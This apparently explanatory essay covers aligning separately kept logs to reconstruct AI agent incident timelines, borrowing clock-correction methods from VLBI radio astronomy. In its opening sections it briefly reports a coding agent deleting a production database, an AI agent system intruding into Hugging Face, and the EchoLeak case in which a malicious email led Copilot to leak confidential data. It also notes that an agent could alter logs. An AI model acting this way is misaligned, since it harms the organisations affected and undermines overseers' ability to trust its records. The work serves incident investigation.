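# Reconstructing an AI incident timeline from logs held by separate parties: what the VLBI method offers and where it fails

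## Logs, clocks and the problem of a common timeline

An incident timeline lists the events in an accident, break-in or other failure in order, with a time for each. Investigators of computer incidents build it mostly from logs, the records that programs write automatically as they run. An AI agent, a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, can leave entries in the logs of several organisations within minutes, and each organisation stamps those entries with its own clocks. Investigators have to put these records on one time scale before they can establish what the agent did first. Radio astronomers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. In very long baseline interferometry (VLBI), distant telescopes record the same signal separately, each with its own atomic clock, and a central facility works out the arrival times later.

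### What a timeline has to settle

Security practitioners use "event" broadly. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, applies the term to any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, including a login attempt or a software update. It limits "incident" to an occurrence that endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or that violates law or security policy. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an incident as an event that involves the use of an AI agent and directly or indirectly causes harm. Under either definition, the timeline has to be inferred. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey in computer security; Breitinger, Studiawan and Hargreaves, 2025) describes event reconstruction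 as an attempt to infer past activity from digital traces.

The order of events is usually the first thing in dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for agent logs, uses the example of a coding agent that deletes a company's production database. Investigators must find out which command ran, which safety check evaluated it and whether a human approved it. A clock error of two seconds could make an approval given one second after the deletion appear to come one second before it, which would reverse the finding on whether a human approved the command before it ran.

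Duration matters because it measures exposure, such as how long a stolen password worked or how long an intruder went unnoticed. The checklist in *Incident Response*, a Portland State University course text, puts reconstructing the timeline first, ahead of the root cause and the reasons for slow detection. That sequence is sensible because causes precede effects, so a reliable order of events rules out many explanations, though it rarely identifies the right one by itself. In the EchoLeak case of 2025, a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues point out that the public advisories described what happened but left out the information that would explain why the agent complied. To explain that, investigators would need the email as the agent received it, the intermediate prompts and the agent's outputs.

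Timelines also establish who knew what, and when. Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, describing an intrusion by an AI agent system. OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, says it detected suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. How precise a timeline must be depends on the question. Dates are enough here, but the database case needs seconds or better.

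### Who holds the logs

An agent that downloads a software package, visits a website and ends up on somebody else's server leaves traces with at least five organisations. Each is a log holder, meaning it keeps its own record of some of the agent's actions, and an outside evaluator may become a sixth.

| Log holder | What its records usually contain | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the agent | Prompts, the model's reasoning, the tool calls it issued and the results that came back | What happened inside other parties' systems after a request arrived |
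| Cloud host | Machines started and stopped, processes, file access, network connections | The task, and the reasoning behind an action |
| Tool or package service | Requests received, the credential used, the response | Which agent sent a request, if several share one credential |
| Visited website | Network address, page requested, time | Who or what was behind the address |
| Victim | Commands run on its own machines, data and credentials touched | The model, its instructions, and everything before the first contact |
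| Outside evaluator | Records from tests it ran itself, and copies that other parties hand over | Whatever nobody handed over |

The developer holds the most detailed records. They include the transcript, which records one agent's run with its reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers (the companies that put an agent to use) keep complete inputs and outputs for the model and the software around it, with timestamps and identifiers. They caution that the reasoning text does not always match the process that produced the action. Users may hold records that nobody else has, such as the permissions they granted or account settings.

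Some of these logs are kept only briefly. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. An investigation that starts in the sixth week after an incident may find that the best log has been deleted.

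Hugging Face, the victim, was in almost the opposite position to the developer. It had records of more than 17,000 events from the intruding agents and could reconstruct their movements through its systems, but it did not know which model had driven them. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an architecture for investigating systems of several agents, observes that legal duties to keep records and report incidents assume that an operator controls its own logs. It adds that once agents from several organisations work together, "no party holds the whole record".

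Logs can be hard to match even within one product. tianpan.co's *The Audit Trail Mismatch* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, describes a team trying to explain a single agent action. The chat log had the user's message but no detail of the tool call. The agent's trace had the tool call, but its timestamps differed from the chat log's by several hundred milliseconds. The tool's log identified the request by a number that appeared nowhere in the agent's record, and the service behind the tool used yet another number. The team ended up matching entries by user and approximate time. When identifiers do not match and investigators have to rely on timestamps, a clock error can attach an action to the wrong request. The post covers only one case and does not show how common the problem is.

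*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the principle that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's actions. It asks developers to build the logging and deployers to configure and protect it. Whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, is responsible for keeping records coherent across organisations. This works for companies that have agreed to connect their systems, but an intruding agent and its victim share no orchestration layer, and neither do an agent and a website it merely visits.

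### What a timestamp refers to

OpenTelemetry's *Logs Data Model*, an open standard for log entries, provides fields for a description of the event, its severity, the machine or program that produced the entry and, optionally, an identifier shared by all entries belonging to one request. It also provides for two times. The source's clock gives the time of the event, and the collector's clock gives the time at which the collecting software observed it. The standard expresses both in nanoseconds, but a time given to the nanosecond can still be four seconds wrong if the clock is.

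A third time is recorded when a storage service receives the entry. Suppose that an agent requests a file at 14:03:07, the collecting software picks up the entry at 14:03:09, and a backlog delays storage until 14:03:40. All three times are correct, but only the first, the source time, belongs on an incident timeline. It may be missing, because OpenTelemetry makes the source time optional and recommends the observed time as a substitute in formats with room for only one. Under Google Cloud's *OTLP log record to log entry mapping*, the logging service fills a single "timestamp" field with the source time if there is one, then the observed time, and failing both, the time at which the entry reached storage. A separate field preserves the storage time, so a reader can sometimes detect the substitution, but anyone who exports only the "timestamp" field may unknowingly compare event times with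 storage times.

Investigators faced both sources of error after the North American blackout of August 2003, when they had to merge records from many control areas. Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, reported that timestamps from different areas did not necessarily agree, either because the recording computers had fallen behind or because nobody had calibrated their clocks to the national time standard. Heinzl and Nissl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how intrusion detectors reason about time, note that a record can arrive late and still carry the right event time. Sorting by event time puts such records in the right order, but if a clock was wrong, investigators need to correct the times themselves.

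It can also be unclear which moment a timestamp marks. A tool call that runs for forty seconds has a start and an end, and a log with one timestamp per call may record either. Medical records have the same problem. Goodwin (2026), in *The Metrology Atlas*, examined recordings from 6,388 surgical patients in Seoul, made by many devices with separate clocks, and found that the time attached to a laboratory value was the time of the specimen. A reader who took it for the time of the result would conclude that the doctors knew the value earlier than they did. An investigator of an AI incident could make the same mistake about an alert by taking the logged time of the suspicious action for the time when a person saw the warning.

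### Offset, rate and UTC

The reference for all these clocks is Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the international time scale that laboratories maintain with atomic clocks. Two numbers describe, to a first approximation, how an ordinary clock departs from it. The clock offset is how far the clock is ahead of UTC (or behind it, if the number is negative) at a chosen moment. The clock rate is how fast that offset grows, in seconds per second, and drift is the growing error that results. If t is the true time and t0 the moment at which somebody measured the offset, the clock shows

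C(t) = t + offset + rate × (t − t0).

A clock that runs fast by 10 parts per million has a rate of 0.00001. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the clock gains 0.86 seconds a day. If it was already 2 seconds fast at noon on Monday, it is about 4.6 seconds fast by noon on Thursday. Investigators need the formula the other way round, to get from a timestamp C back to the true time:

t = t0 + (C − t0 − offset) / (1 + rate).

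An entry stamped 12:00:00 on that Thursday therefore belongs at about 11:59:55.4. The clock model for that log holder consists of the offset, the rate and any jumps. Rates of this size are not unusual. Goodwin gives figures for three devices, which ran at −63, +25 and +104 parts per million relative to the computer that recorded them. Uncorrected, the last would gain 9 seconds a day.

Those rates are relative to a computer whose own error against UTC is unknown, so Goodwin claims no link to UTC for any time in the dataset. Comparing two incident logs likewise shows only how their clocks differ in offset and rate. That is enough to put the events in order, but establishing that the first happened at 14:03 UTC requires at least one clock with a known relation to UTC.

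Most computers obtain UTC over a network, through the Network Time Protocol (NTP). The computer requests the time from a server, measures how long the exchange took, and adjusts its clock on the assumption that the request and the reply took equally long. *Time Is Wrong Everywhere All at Once*, an essay by the software developer Barking Iguana, puts the error of a well-configured computer at a few milliseconds. The alternative is a satellite receiver, which derives the time from the signals of GPS satellites, each controlled by its own atomic clocks. *Software and techniques for VLBI data processing and analysis* (Janssen, Radcliffe and Wagner, 2022) puts the uncertainty of GPS time at VLBI telescopes at around 20 nanoseconds, roughly a hundred thousand times smaller than the error of ordinary network time.

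"Well-configured" is an important condition. Heinzl and Nissl cite a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers in which only about 74% were within 10 seconds of a reference clock. That figure is probably too pessimistic for a large cloud provider today, but an incident can involve any server on the internet, including badly maintained ones. A University of Illinois lecture gives an example of the problem this can cause. Server A sells the last seat on a flight, logs the sale at 9:15:32.45 and sends server B a message that the flight is full. Server B logs the message at 9:10:10.11. If the two logs are merged by timestamp, the seat appears to have been sold five minutes after the flight filled up. Here the content of the entries reveals the error, because B cannot have received the message before A sent it, so A's clock must be at least 5 minutes and 22 seconds ahead of B's.

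Two unrelated entries offer no such help. According to Heinzl and Nissl, if each clock has a known maximum error, the timestamps prove which event came first only when they differ by more than the sum of the two maximum errors. If two servers each stay within 5 milliseconds of UTC, the timestamps must differ by more than 10 milliseconds. If each server is only accurate to within 10 seconds, they must differ by more than 20 seconds, and an agent can do a great deal in that time. The rule can't be used without these error bounds, which are often missing. Heinzl and Nissl audited published intrusion detectors and found that the current ones that work from provenance records (which process touched which file) state no bound on clock error.

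### The comparison with radio astronomy

VLBI works with clocks that are not perfectly synchronised. Telescopes, sometimes on different continents, observe the same source, and each timestamps the incoming signal with its own atomic clock. A central facility called the correlator then lines up the recordings and measures the delays between them. *A Review of VLBI Instrumentation* stresses that the clocks are independent and that astronomers do not know their relative offsets exactly beforehand, so the correlator has to try several delays around the expected one. It applies a clock model to each station, which Janssen and colleagues describe as an offset and a drift, the same two quantities as in the formula above. The offset can be large. In *VLBI observations of jupiter with the initial test station of LOFAR* (2008), two arrays recorded the planet's radio bursts with timing accurate only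 to about a second. Using the recorded data, the astronomers later measured the offset between the recordings as 10.0723328 seconds, with a resolution of 1.6 microseconds.

No published work appears to apply VLBI to combining separately kept incident logs afterwards, so the case for it has to rest on the practice of the two fields. Related methods exist closer to computing. *WiPal* (2008) merges recordings of wireless network traffic made by separate machines. It uses transmissions that both machines captured to convert one machine's timestamps to the other's with a linear function, made up of an offset and a rate. Goodwin aligns the surgical recordings in a similar way, using among other things the bursts of electrical interference from surgical instruments that appear in both the heart and the brain traces. The median timing error between those two traces fell from 794 to 42 milliseconds.

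Such methods depend on shared events, which two or more log holders recorded. For an AI agent, the typical shared event is a request that one party sent and another received. Telescopes record the same signal for as long as they observe together, whereas a developer and a victim may share only a handful of requests, separated by hours of events that only one of them recorded. During those hours, the timeline depends on the clock model. A company facing a lawsuit, or an agent with access to the server that stores the log, may also have the reason or the means to alter the entries, whereas hardly anyone has a reason to falsify a telescope recording.

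## How VLBI recovers arrival times from separate clocks

Astronomers use VLBI to measure how much later a radio wave reached one telescope than another. From many such delays they work out where the source lies on the sky, how far apart the telescopes are and how far the Earth has turned. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so the measured delays must be very accurate. A station clock can easily be 100 microseconds off, so subtracting one station's timestamps from another's could misplace a telescope by 30 kilometres. Astronomers therefore use the timestamps only to choose where the correlator starts searching for the common signal, and then use that signal to work out how far the two clocks differ.

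### What each station records

Most VLBI stations keep time with a hydrogen maser, an atomic clock that takes its frequency from hydrogen atoms. The maser paces the receiver and the digitiser, which turns the incoming radio noise into timestamped samples. The maser runs very evenly. Janssen and colleagues put the instability of a typical station clock below one part in 10¹³ over 100 seconds, so it wanders by no more than about 10 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) in that time. But the clock can still be wrong, because somebody has to set it and its frequency is always slightly too high or too low.

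GPS supplies the right time, though less precisely. Each station continuously compares its own clock with a GPS receiver and logs the difference. This gives the stations a common time scale, UTC as GPS delivers it, but each station still timestamps its samples with its own maser. Arrays whose antennas are within walking distance can distribute a single clock signal by cable. Intercontinental networks have no such link, so the correlator has to use a clock model instead. After the observations, each station sends its recordings and its log to the correlator.

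### Predicting the delay

The correlator's staff begin with the logged differences, usually fitting a straight line to them to get the clock offset and rate. *Setting correlator clocks for VGOS CONT17 processing* (Corey and Himwich, 2018), a memo from MIT's Haystack Observatory, describes this method. *Methods of VGOS correlation and post-processing* (Hoak, 2025), a set of training slides from the same observatory, gives an example of a station whose clock differed from GPS by 126.074 microseconds and had a rate of −6.219 × 10⁻¹³, or about 54 nanoseconds a day. An ordinary computer clock with an error of 10 parts per million drifts about 16 million times faster.

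The clock model is one part of the prediction. The other is the geometric delay, the extra time that the wave needs to reach the second telescope. Software calculates it from the positions of the telescopes, the direction of the source, the orientation of the Earth, the tides and the delay in the atmosphere. Corey and Himwich write the whole as

total delay = geometric delay + clock B − clock A + residual.

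If station B's clock is ahead, the wave's arrival there is timestamped too late and the delay looks longer, so the clock offset is added. The first three terms make up the prediction. The residual is the error in that prediction, which the correlator has to find in the recordings.

In one of Hoak's examples, two telescopes in Maryland and Massachusetts observed a distant galaxy for 30 seconds. The predicted delay, which included a clock difference of 229 microseconds, was −1,457.829 microseconds. It was negative because the wave reached Massachusetts first. The recordings matched best at −1,457.442 microseconds, leaving a residual of 0.387 microseconds, which Hoak calls "a bit large" and attributes to the clock models.

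### Finding the common signal

A distant galaxy emits radio noise, and both recordings contain the same noise beneath much stronger noise from the receivers. To find it, the correlator shifts one recording against the other, multiplies the two sample by sample and averages the products. In the notation of Janssen and colleagues, slightly adapted, the cross-correlation is

R(τ) = (1/2T) ∫ E_B(t) · E_A*(t − τ) dt, with t running from −T to T.

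Here E_A and E_B are the two stations' recorded signals, τ is the trial delay and 2T is the length of signal the correlator averages. The star marks the complex conjugate, because the software handles the signals as complex numbers. At a wrong trial delay, the products are negative as often as positive and average to nearly zero. At the right delay, the part common to both signals is multiplied by itself, so its products all have the same sign and R(τ) has a peak. Astronomers call this "finding fringes", after the interference pattern that two matching signals produce.

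The peak is tiny, at about 0.07 per cent correlation in Hoak's example. It was still unmistakable, because 30 seconds at 64 million samples per second yield 1.9 billion products in each frequency channel, and averaging that many products reduces the correlation from pure noise to about 0.002 per cent. Combining the channels makes the delay more precise because together they cover a wide range of frequencies. The formal error of the delay was about 110 picoseconds when the software estimated it within individual channels and 1.3 picoseconds when it combined them.

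Before processing a whole session, the staff search for the peak on a strong source. NICT's *Correlation Processing*, a guide from Japan's national institute for communications technology, describes such a search on the quasar 3C273B. The operator temporarily enters the clock difference measured by GPS, or zero if there is no measurement, and has the correlator try 1,024 or more delays instead of the usual 32. Four frequency channels each showed a peak, at −3.24 to −3.29 microseconds from the prediction. This agreement is good evidence that the peak is real, since noise is unlikely to produce peaks so close together in all four channels. The operator then enters a clock offset of −3.25 microseconds and a small clock rate, and runs the correlator on all the observations.

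The example also shows why the search has to come first. At 8 million samples per second, 32 trial delays cover 4 microseconds, or 2 microseconds on either side of the predicted delay. Without the correction, the peak would have fallen outside that range, and the correlator would have missed it for the entire session.

### Correcting the clock model

It may seem risky to start from a prediction with known errors in it. Cappallo (2017), in *fourfit user's manual*, the handbook for a widely used search program, explains why it does little harm. If C is the calculated delay and O the true one, the search measures the residual O − C, and adding the two gives

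O = C + (O − C).

If the prediction for the Maryland and Massachusetts telescopes had been 0.3 microseconds higher, the residual would have been 0.3 microseconds lower, and the total would have stayed the same. This holds as long as the prediction is close enough for the search to find the peak.

The delay in a single observation shows only the sum of any clock error and any error in the geometry, so the staff separate the two by observing many sources in different directions. As the Earth turns, the geometric delay changes in a way that depends on the source's direction, whereas the clock difference stays constant or changes steadily. A residual that is the same in every direction therefore suggests a clock error. For this reason, Hoak recommends tuning the clocks on sources spread around the sky, so that the observations cover the whole session.

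Hardin and Haftings call this step the clock pass in *Understanding Correlator Feedback*, slides from the US Naval Observatory. The staff correlate relatively few observations, measure how far the peaks lie from the prediction and how that distance changes over time, and add these values to the stations' clock offsets and rates. The remaining error should be no more than 20 nanoseconds, and ideally no more than 10, before they process all the observations. This preparation is worthwhile because a 24-hour session with 14 stations takes the Haystack correlator about 59 hours to process.

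Corey and Himwich report that in the older two-band geodetic network, clock models based on GPS alone typically leave residuals of a few hundred nanoseconds to a few microseconds, depending on the pair of stations. After staff adjust each station by a constant amount, the residuals typically fall within 10 nanoseconds. The scatter from one observation to the next is also below 10 nanoseconds, so the rest of the model (positions, Earth rotation, atmosphere) was already good to that level and the clocks caused most of the error.

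The GPS comparison misses by much more than GPS's own error of about 20 nanoseconds because it measures the clock but not the path that the signal takes to reach it. The wave crosses the antenna, and the signal then travels through the receiver and a long cable before the digitiser timestamps it. According to Corey and Himwich, this instrumental delay accounts for most of the large residuals. Walker (1995), in *GPS–VLBI Clock Differences*, had already found that the two methods disagreed by amounts specific to each station of an American array, ranging from −70 to +140 nanoseconds relative to the station at Los Alamos. Nobody knew the cause at the time, but Walker proposed using the values as corrections anyway and watching for changes. This works as long as the delay is constant. A server that takes a fixed time to log each request would likewise appear to have a slow or fast clock, and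 the same kind of correction would work equally well.

### An error that all stations share

The search measures differences between clocks. If every clock is ahead by the same amount δ, then δ cancels out because the formula for the total delay contains (clock B + δ) − (clock A + δ). Adding a second to every clock model would therefore not change the predicted delays. Corey and Himwich call this undetermined shared offset a "universal clock adjustment".

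The error still has an effect because the Earth keeps turning. If all timestamps are late by δ, the analysis assumes that the Earth had turned slightly further than it really had when the telescopes observed the source. The error therefore appears in UT1, the time scale defined by the Earth's rotation. Haystack's staff tested this by correlating a whole session twice, once with all clocks shifted by the same amount. The two values of UT1 differed by exactly the shift, as expected.

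Corey and Himwich also measured how little a shift common to all the clocks changes a single delay. A common shift of 100 microseconds changed the delay between a South African and a Japanese telescope by 218.3 picoseconds, within 0.4 picoseconds of the calculated value. Even a common shift of one second changed the delay between telescopes on Spitsbergen and in Germany by only 0.6 microseconds. Astronomers can detect such an error only if they know the Earth's rotation from another source. Otherwise they must choose the common offset by convention. In the 1990s they set the instrumental correction of one telescope in Hawaii to zero and defined all others relative to it. Its true delay was not zero, so the published UT1 values contain a constant bias, but they do not jump whenever somebody revises the clock models.

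The memo's immediate purpose was to correct a related mistake. When the staff first processed a 2017 campaign with six stations, they put most of the instrumental delay into a later step of the analysis, which corrected the delays but not the timestamps of the samples. The recordings lined up even though the timestamps of some stations disagreed by as much as 1.4 microseconds, so good alignment did not show that the timestamps were right. UT1 values from different pairs of stations would have disagreed by as much, while the formal error of a day's UT1 measurement was about 0.8 microseconds. In the second processing, the staff moved the delays into the clock model and brought the disagreement below 0.1 microseconds.

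### Closure around three stations

With three stations, astronomers can check the three delays against each other. Let T_A, T_B and T_C be the true arrival times of one wavefront, and c_A, c_B and c_C the errors of the clocks. The delays between the pairs are

AB = (T_B + c_B) − (T_A + c_A)

BC = (T_C + c_C) − (T_B + c_B)

CA = (T_A + c_A) − (T_C + c_C).

Each term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so AB + BC + CA = 0. This sum is called the closure delay, and a closure check tests whether it is zero. The clock errors cancel whatever their size. If B's clock is an hour fast, AB comes out an hour too long and BC an hour too short, and the sum is still zero. A closure check therefore cannot reveal a wrong station clock. According to *Observable quality assessment of broadband very long baseline interferometry system* (2021), the same applies to anything that shifts all of a station's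 delays equally, including the atmosphere above it and an error in its position.

The check is still useful because the correlator measures the three delays separately, each from a different pair of recordings, so a fault that affects only one pair makes the sum differ from zero. The most common cause in VLBI is the structure of the source. Many of the galaxies observed have a jet and are not simple points, and pairs of telescopes at different distances and angles respond to different parts of it. Jaron, Baldreich and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Source Structure in Geodetic VLBI on the Visibility Level*, modelled the shape of one such galaxy, 3C418, and removed its effect from the data. The closure delays then clustered more closely around zero, although some clear misfits remained. *A High-frequency Geodetic VLBI Experiment for Optical Clock Comparison* (2026), which explores VLBI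 as a way to compare distant optical clocks, also identifies source structure as a major contributor to the uncertainty.

All three delays must refer to the same wavefront. *The impacts of source structure on geodetic parameters* (2017) explains that, by convention, the time attached to a delay is the moment when the wave passes the first station of the pair, which is A for AB and B for BC. AB and BC delays with the same time attached therefore belong to different wavefronts, and analysts have to correct for the difference before they interpret the sum. If the wave takes 10 milliseconds to travel from A to B and the delay BC is changing by 1 microsecond per second, omitting the correction causes an error of 10 nanoseconds. That is more than 200 times the typical spread of 43 picoseconds that *Towards an Astronomical Use of New-Generation Geodetic Observations* (2026) reports for closure delays.

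The Event Horizon Telescope, a network that observes the surroundings of black holes, has had faults of both types. *Persistent Asymmetric Structure of Sagittarius A\* on Event Horizon Scales* (Fish, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) uses closure phases, which add up the phase of the wave around a triangle in the same way. From 29 March to 2 April 2011, a less stable rubidium clock drove the digitisers at the Californian site by mistake, in place of the maser. The astronomers checked sources they knew well and found no effect on closure, so closure would not have revealed the wrong clock. In 2009, an unwanted frequency band leaked into the comparison between two neighbouring antennas at the same site. This fault affected only that pair, so the triangles containing it did not close, and the team left them out of the analysis.

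Closure can also help astronomers find a weak signal. Once they have firm values for the delays between A and B and between B and C, the sum predicts the delay between A and C. Fish and colleagues note that astronomers can then search a much narrower range for that delay.

### When the search fails

If a clock offset lies outside the search window, no peak appears, which delays the work but can't be mistaken for a result. The standard window at Haystack extends 2 microseconds on either side of the prediction, and the staff can widen it to 16. When a signal is missing, Hoak advises first ruling out other causes by trying a partner station that has already produced fringes, trying another source, and checking that the recording contains the expected frequencies. The staff then look up the GPS comparison logged closest in time and widen the window. If that fails, they search around offsets of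 plus or minus one second, in case the digitiser started on the wrong second.

The most precise measurement, the delay that combines all the frequency channels, has an ambiguity that is easier to overlook. It repeats every 31 nanoseconds, so a clock error of 40 nanoseconds can look like one of 9. The coarser delay from within the channels is needed to determine which repetition is correct. This is one reason the staff reduce the coarse residuals to less than 15 nanoseconds before going on.

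A wrong clock rate can make the signal partly or completely cancel itself. This happens when the delay changes too quickly during the periods of about a second over which the correlator averages the products. At an observing frequency of 10 gigahertz, a rate error of 10⁻¹⁰ moves the signal through a full cycle in one second. Masers normally have far smaller rate errors. Hoak treats a rate above 10⁻¹², or 86 nanoseconds a day, as a possible sign of a faulty maser, even though the straight-line model could account for it.

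Irregular wandering is worse than a steady rate because subtracting a straight line does not remove it. The signal adds up only while the two clocks stay in step to within a small fraction of a cycle, a condition astronomers call coherence. A cycle lasts 100 picoseconds at 10 gigahertz but only about 4 at the Event Horizon Telescope's 229 gigahertz, so a clock that wanders by 10 picoseconds would do little harm at the lower frequency but spoil the measurement at the higher one. The search can find a clock's offset and rate afterwards, but erratic movement within the averaging period weakens or erases the peak, which holds the information needed for the correction.

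### CHIME: correcting a poor clock afterwards

The Canadian telescope CHIME detects fast radio bursts, brief flashes from distant galaxies. Its operators wanted to locate them with additional telescopes up to thousands of kilometres away, but CHIME's main clock was not steady enough. Mena-Parra, Leung and colleagues (2021), in *A clock stabilization system for CHIME/FRB Outriggers*, set a target of 200 picoseconds for the clock error. The clock, a quartz crystal that GPS signals keep on time, wandered by about 6 nanoseconds, 30 times the target. The bursts also arrive without warning, and the telescope cannot turn towards a reference source, so the clock has to keep accurate time until one passes overhead, perhaps hours later.

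There was a hydrogen maser on the site, but the engineers could not simply switch to it. CHIME's software assumes that the signal pacing the samples and the time code attached to them agree, and two separate devices cannot guarantee this. They left the crystal in charge and fed the maser's signal into one of the telescope's spare inputs, where the digitiser recorded it like a signal from the sky. Since the maser is the steadier of the two over the relevant periods, any irregularity in the recorded tone must come from the crystal. A clock error Δτ shifts the phase of a tone of frequency ν by

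Δφ = 2πνΔτ,

so an error of 1 nanosecond shifts a 500-megahertz tone by half a cycle. The software reads the crystal's error from the phase at many frequencies and removes it from the burst data afterwards.

Two details of the correction limit its accuracy. First, the maser's frequency is slightly off, which produces a steady drift of about 50 nanoseconds a day. The software has to subtract this drift to avoid attributing it to the crystal. Second, CHIME normally stores a snapshot of the maser's signal only every 30 seconds and interpolates linearly between them. GPS corrections make the crystal speed up and slow down within seconds, and tracking these changes requires snapshots less than about half a second apart. When the team published its results, it was changing the software to store the maser's signal more often.

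To test the system, Mena-Parra and colleagues used a smaller telescope 400 metres away, which had its own crystal clock and sampled the same maser. Both telescopes observed the bright radio source Cygnus A. Because they were under the same patch of atmosphere, any delay left after subtracting the geometric delay had to come from their clocks. In 45 measurements over nine days, the clock difference derived from Cygnus A agreed with the one derived from the maser to about 30 picoseconds. This is strong evidence that the correction transfers the maser's time accurately to both telescopes, but it doesn't test the maser itself, because the maser's errors were common to both and cancelled in the comparison.

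## Aligning logs by the events that two parties both recorded

CHIME's recordings contained the maser's tone throughout, so the engineers could work out the crystal's error at almost any moment. Incident logs contain no such tone. Investigators have to rely on whatever requests, replies and file transfers happen to appear in two parties' records. Each part of the VLBI procedure still has a counterpart:

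| VLBI | Incident logs |
|---|---|
| Station | Log holder |
| Time tag on each sample | Timestamp on each entry |
| Common signal from the sky | Shared events, such as a request that one party sent and another received |
| Geometric delay, which software calculates | Network delay, which investigators can only estimate or bound |
| Correlator | The investigator who has copies of all the logs |

Shared events are much scarcer than radio samples, but each can be far more informative. A single radio sample is noise that can't be identified on its own, whereas a log entry can contain a unique request number. If that number appears in both logs, this one match may be enough to estimate a usable clock offset.

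The network delay is the more serious difference, because no software can calculate it from known positions. A request's travel time depends on its route through the internet and the queues along the way, and nobody can reconstruct these afterwards. Mani, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *iHorology*, used two months of data from an accurate reference clock in Sydney that exchanged messages with 479 time servers around the world, mostly once a second. The route to a typical server changed tens to hundreds of times, and the round-trip time rose or fell by anything from a few milliseconds to more than 100. Investigators therefore have to estimate the delay from the same log entries they use to compare the clocks.

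### Matching entries by identifiers

Two timestamps can be used to compare clocks only if they belong to the same event. The safest way to match entries is by their content, ignoring the time. The team in tianpan.co's example matched entries by user and approximate time, which in effect assumed that the clocks roughly agreed. That may be good enough for finding an entry, but not for measuring the difference between the clocks. If an agent sends a request every three seconds and the receiver's clock is three seconds fast, matching by time pairs each request with the receiver's entry for the previous one, and the clocks appear to agree perfectly.

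Request numbers are the best identifiers when both parties log them. A number that the sender creates and transmits with the request can appear in both logs. If the service creates the number, the sender has it only if the service returns it and the sender keeps the response. Retries are a common source of error. A program that receives no answer may send the same request again under the same number, and an investigator who pairs the first sending with the second arrival will add the wait between attempts to the estimated clock offset.

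Matching file hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents, show that two parties held the same file. If the agent wrote a program itself and copied it to the victim's server, a match is strong evidence that both logs recorded that transfer. A match is much weaker evidence for a popular software package, because the hash identifies only the file, and thousands of machines may download it on the same day.

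Credentials such as access keys can link log entries across services, but the rightful owner of a stolen key may be using it at the same time, and several agents may share a key. Account names are even weaker evidence, since the same name can belong to different people on different services.

Several weak identifiers can together identify a single event. In *Accurate Offline Synchronization of Distributed Traces Using Kernel-Level Events*, Poirier, Roy and Dagenais match packets in two machines' recordings by 31 bytes from the packet headers. The network addresses and port numbers identify the connection, and the sequence numbers and flags identify the packet within it with high probability. Ordinary application logs rarely contain sequence numbers, but a victim that recorded its raw network traffic would have them.

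### Matching by the pattern of activity

If the logs share no usable identifiers, investigators can still compare their patterns of activity, much as a VLBI correlator searches recordings for a common signal. The method works on lists of separate events as well as on continuous recordings. *Clock synchronization by remote detection of correlated photon pairs* (Ho, Lamas-Linares and Kurtsiefer, 2009) applies it to photon pairs that are split between two detectors. Each detector has its own clock and also registers many unrelated photons, and nothing about a photon shows which pair it came from. The software shifts one list of detection times against the other and counts the coincidences at each trial offset. In one test, the detectors registered about 68,000 and 56,000 photons a second, including only about 1,280 pairs. One second of data was enough to put the offset at 53.599160 milliseconds,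 give or take 2 nanoseconds.

Incident logs have far fewer entries, so chance matches matter more. Suppose a lab's log shows 40 outgoing requests in an hour, and the victim's log shows 400 incoming requests from all its users. An investigator tries 6,000 offsets, from five minutes slow to five minutes fast in steps of a tenth of a second, and counts the matches at each. If the entries fall at random, a wrong offset produces 0.44 matches on average. But across all 6,000 offsets, there is about a 45 per cent chance that at least one wrong offset produces five or more matches, and about a 0.3 per cent chance that one produces seven or more. If 30 of the lab's 40 requests went to the victim, the correct offset would stand out, but if only five did, a wrong offset could easily match as many by chance. Ho and colleagues use a similar test, in which a peak more than six standard deviations above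 the background has less than a 1 per cent chance of being wrong if there are fewer than ten million trial offsets.

These probabilities do not apply to jobs that run at fixed intervals. If both logs record a status check every minute for an hour, all 60 checks match at the correct offset, but 59 still match at an offset that is wrong by exactly one minute, and a few missing entries could make the wrong offset look better. Two unrelated jobs are even more misleading. If the lab backs up a file every minute and the victim independently rotates a log every minute, the two series line up perfectly at some offset that is unrelated to the difference between the clocks.

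*Decoy State-based Time Synchronization* (Tiefenthaler, Thiel and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same ambiguity in quantum cryptography. The sender emits light pulses at regular intervals, so their timing alone leaves the offset uncertain by any whole number of intervals. But the sender also varies the brightness of the pulses at random, and this pattern matches at only one offset. In simulations, the receiver needed to detect only a few hundred photons to find that offset. In logs, irregular pauses between an agent's actions or the varying sizes of its file transfers could serve the same purpose. An agent that checks every ten seconds whether a program has finished produces no such pattern, so it makes sense to remove regular entries before aligning the logs. *LogMaster* (2010), a tool that looks for related events in the logs of large computer clusters, also removes such entries before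 its analysis.

Drift also blurs the peak. In another test, Ho and colleagues used ordinary crystal clocks and found no clear peak with steps of 2 microseconds, because the offset changed too much during the recording. A peak appeared after they merged every eight neighbouring steps into one. Two measurements about a second apart gave offsets of 374,505 and 374,292 microseconds, a relative drift of about 200 parts per million. The clocks used for incident logs drift more slowly, but the logs cover much longer periods. At 10 parts per million the offset changes by 0.216 seconds in six hours, so the correct matches would spread over at least three steps of a tenth of a second. Investigators can use wider steps or align the log in shorter stretches.

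### The offset from a request and its reply

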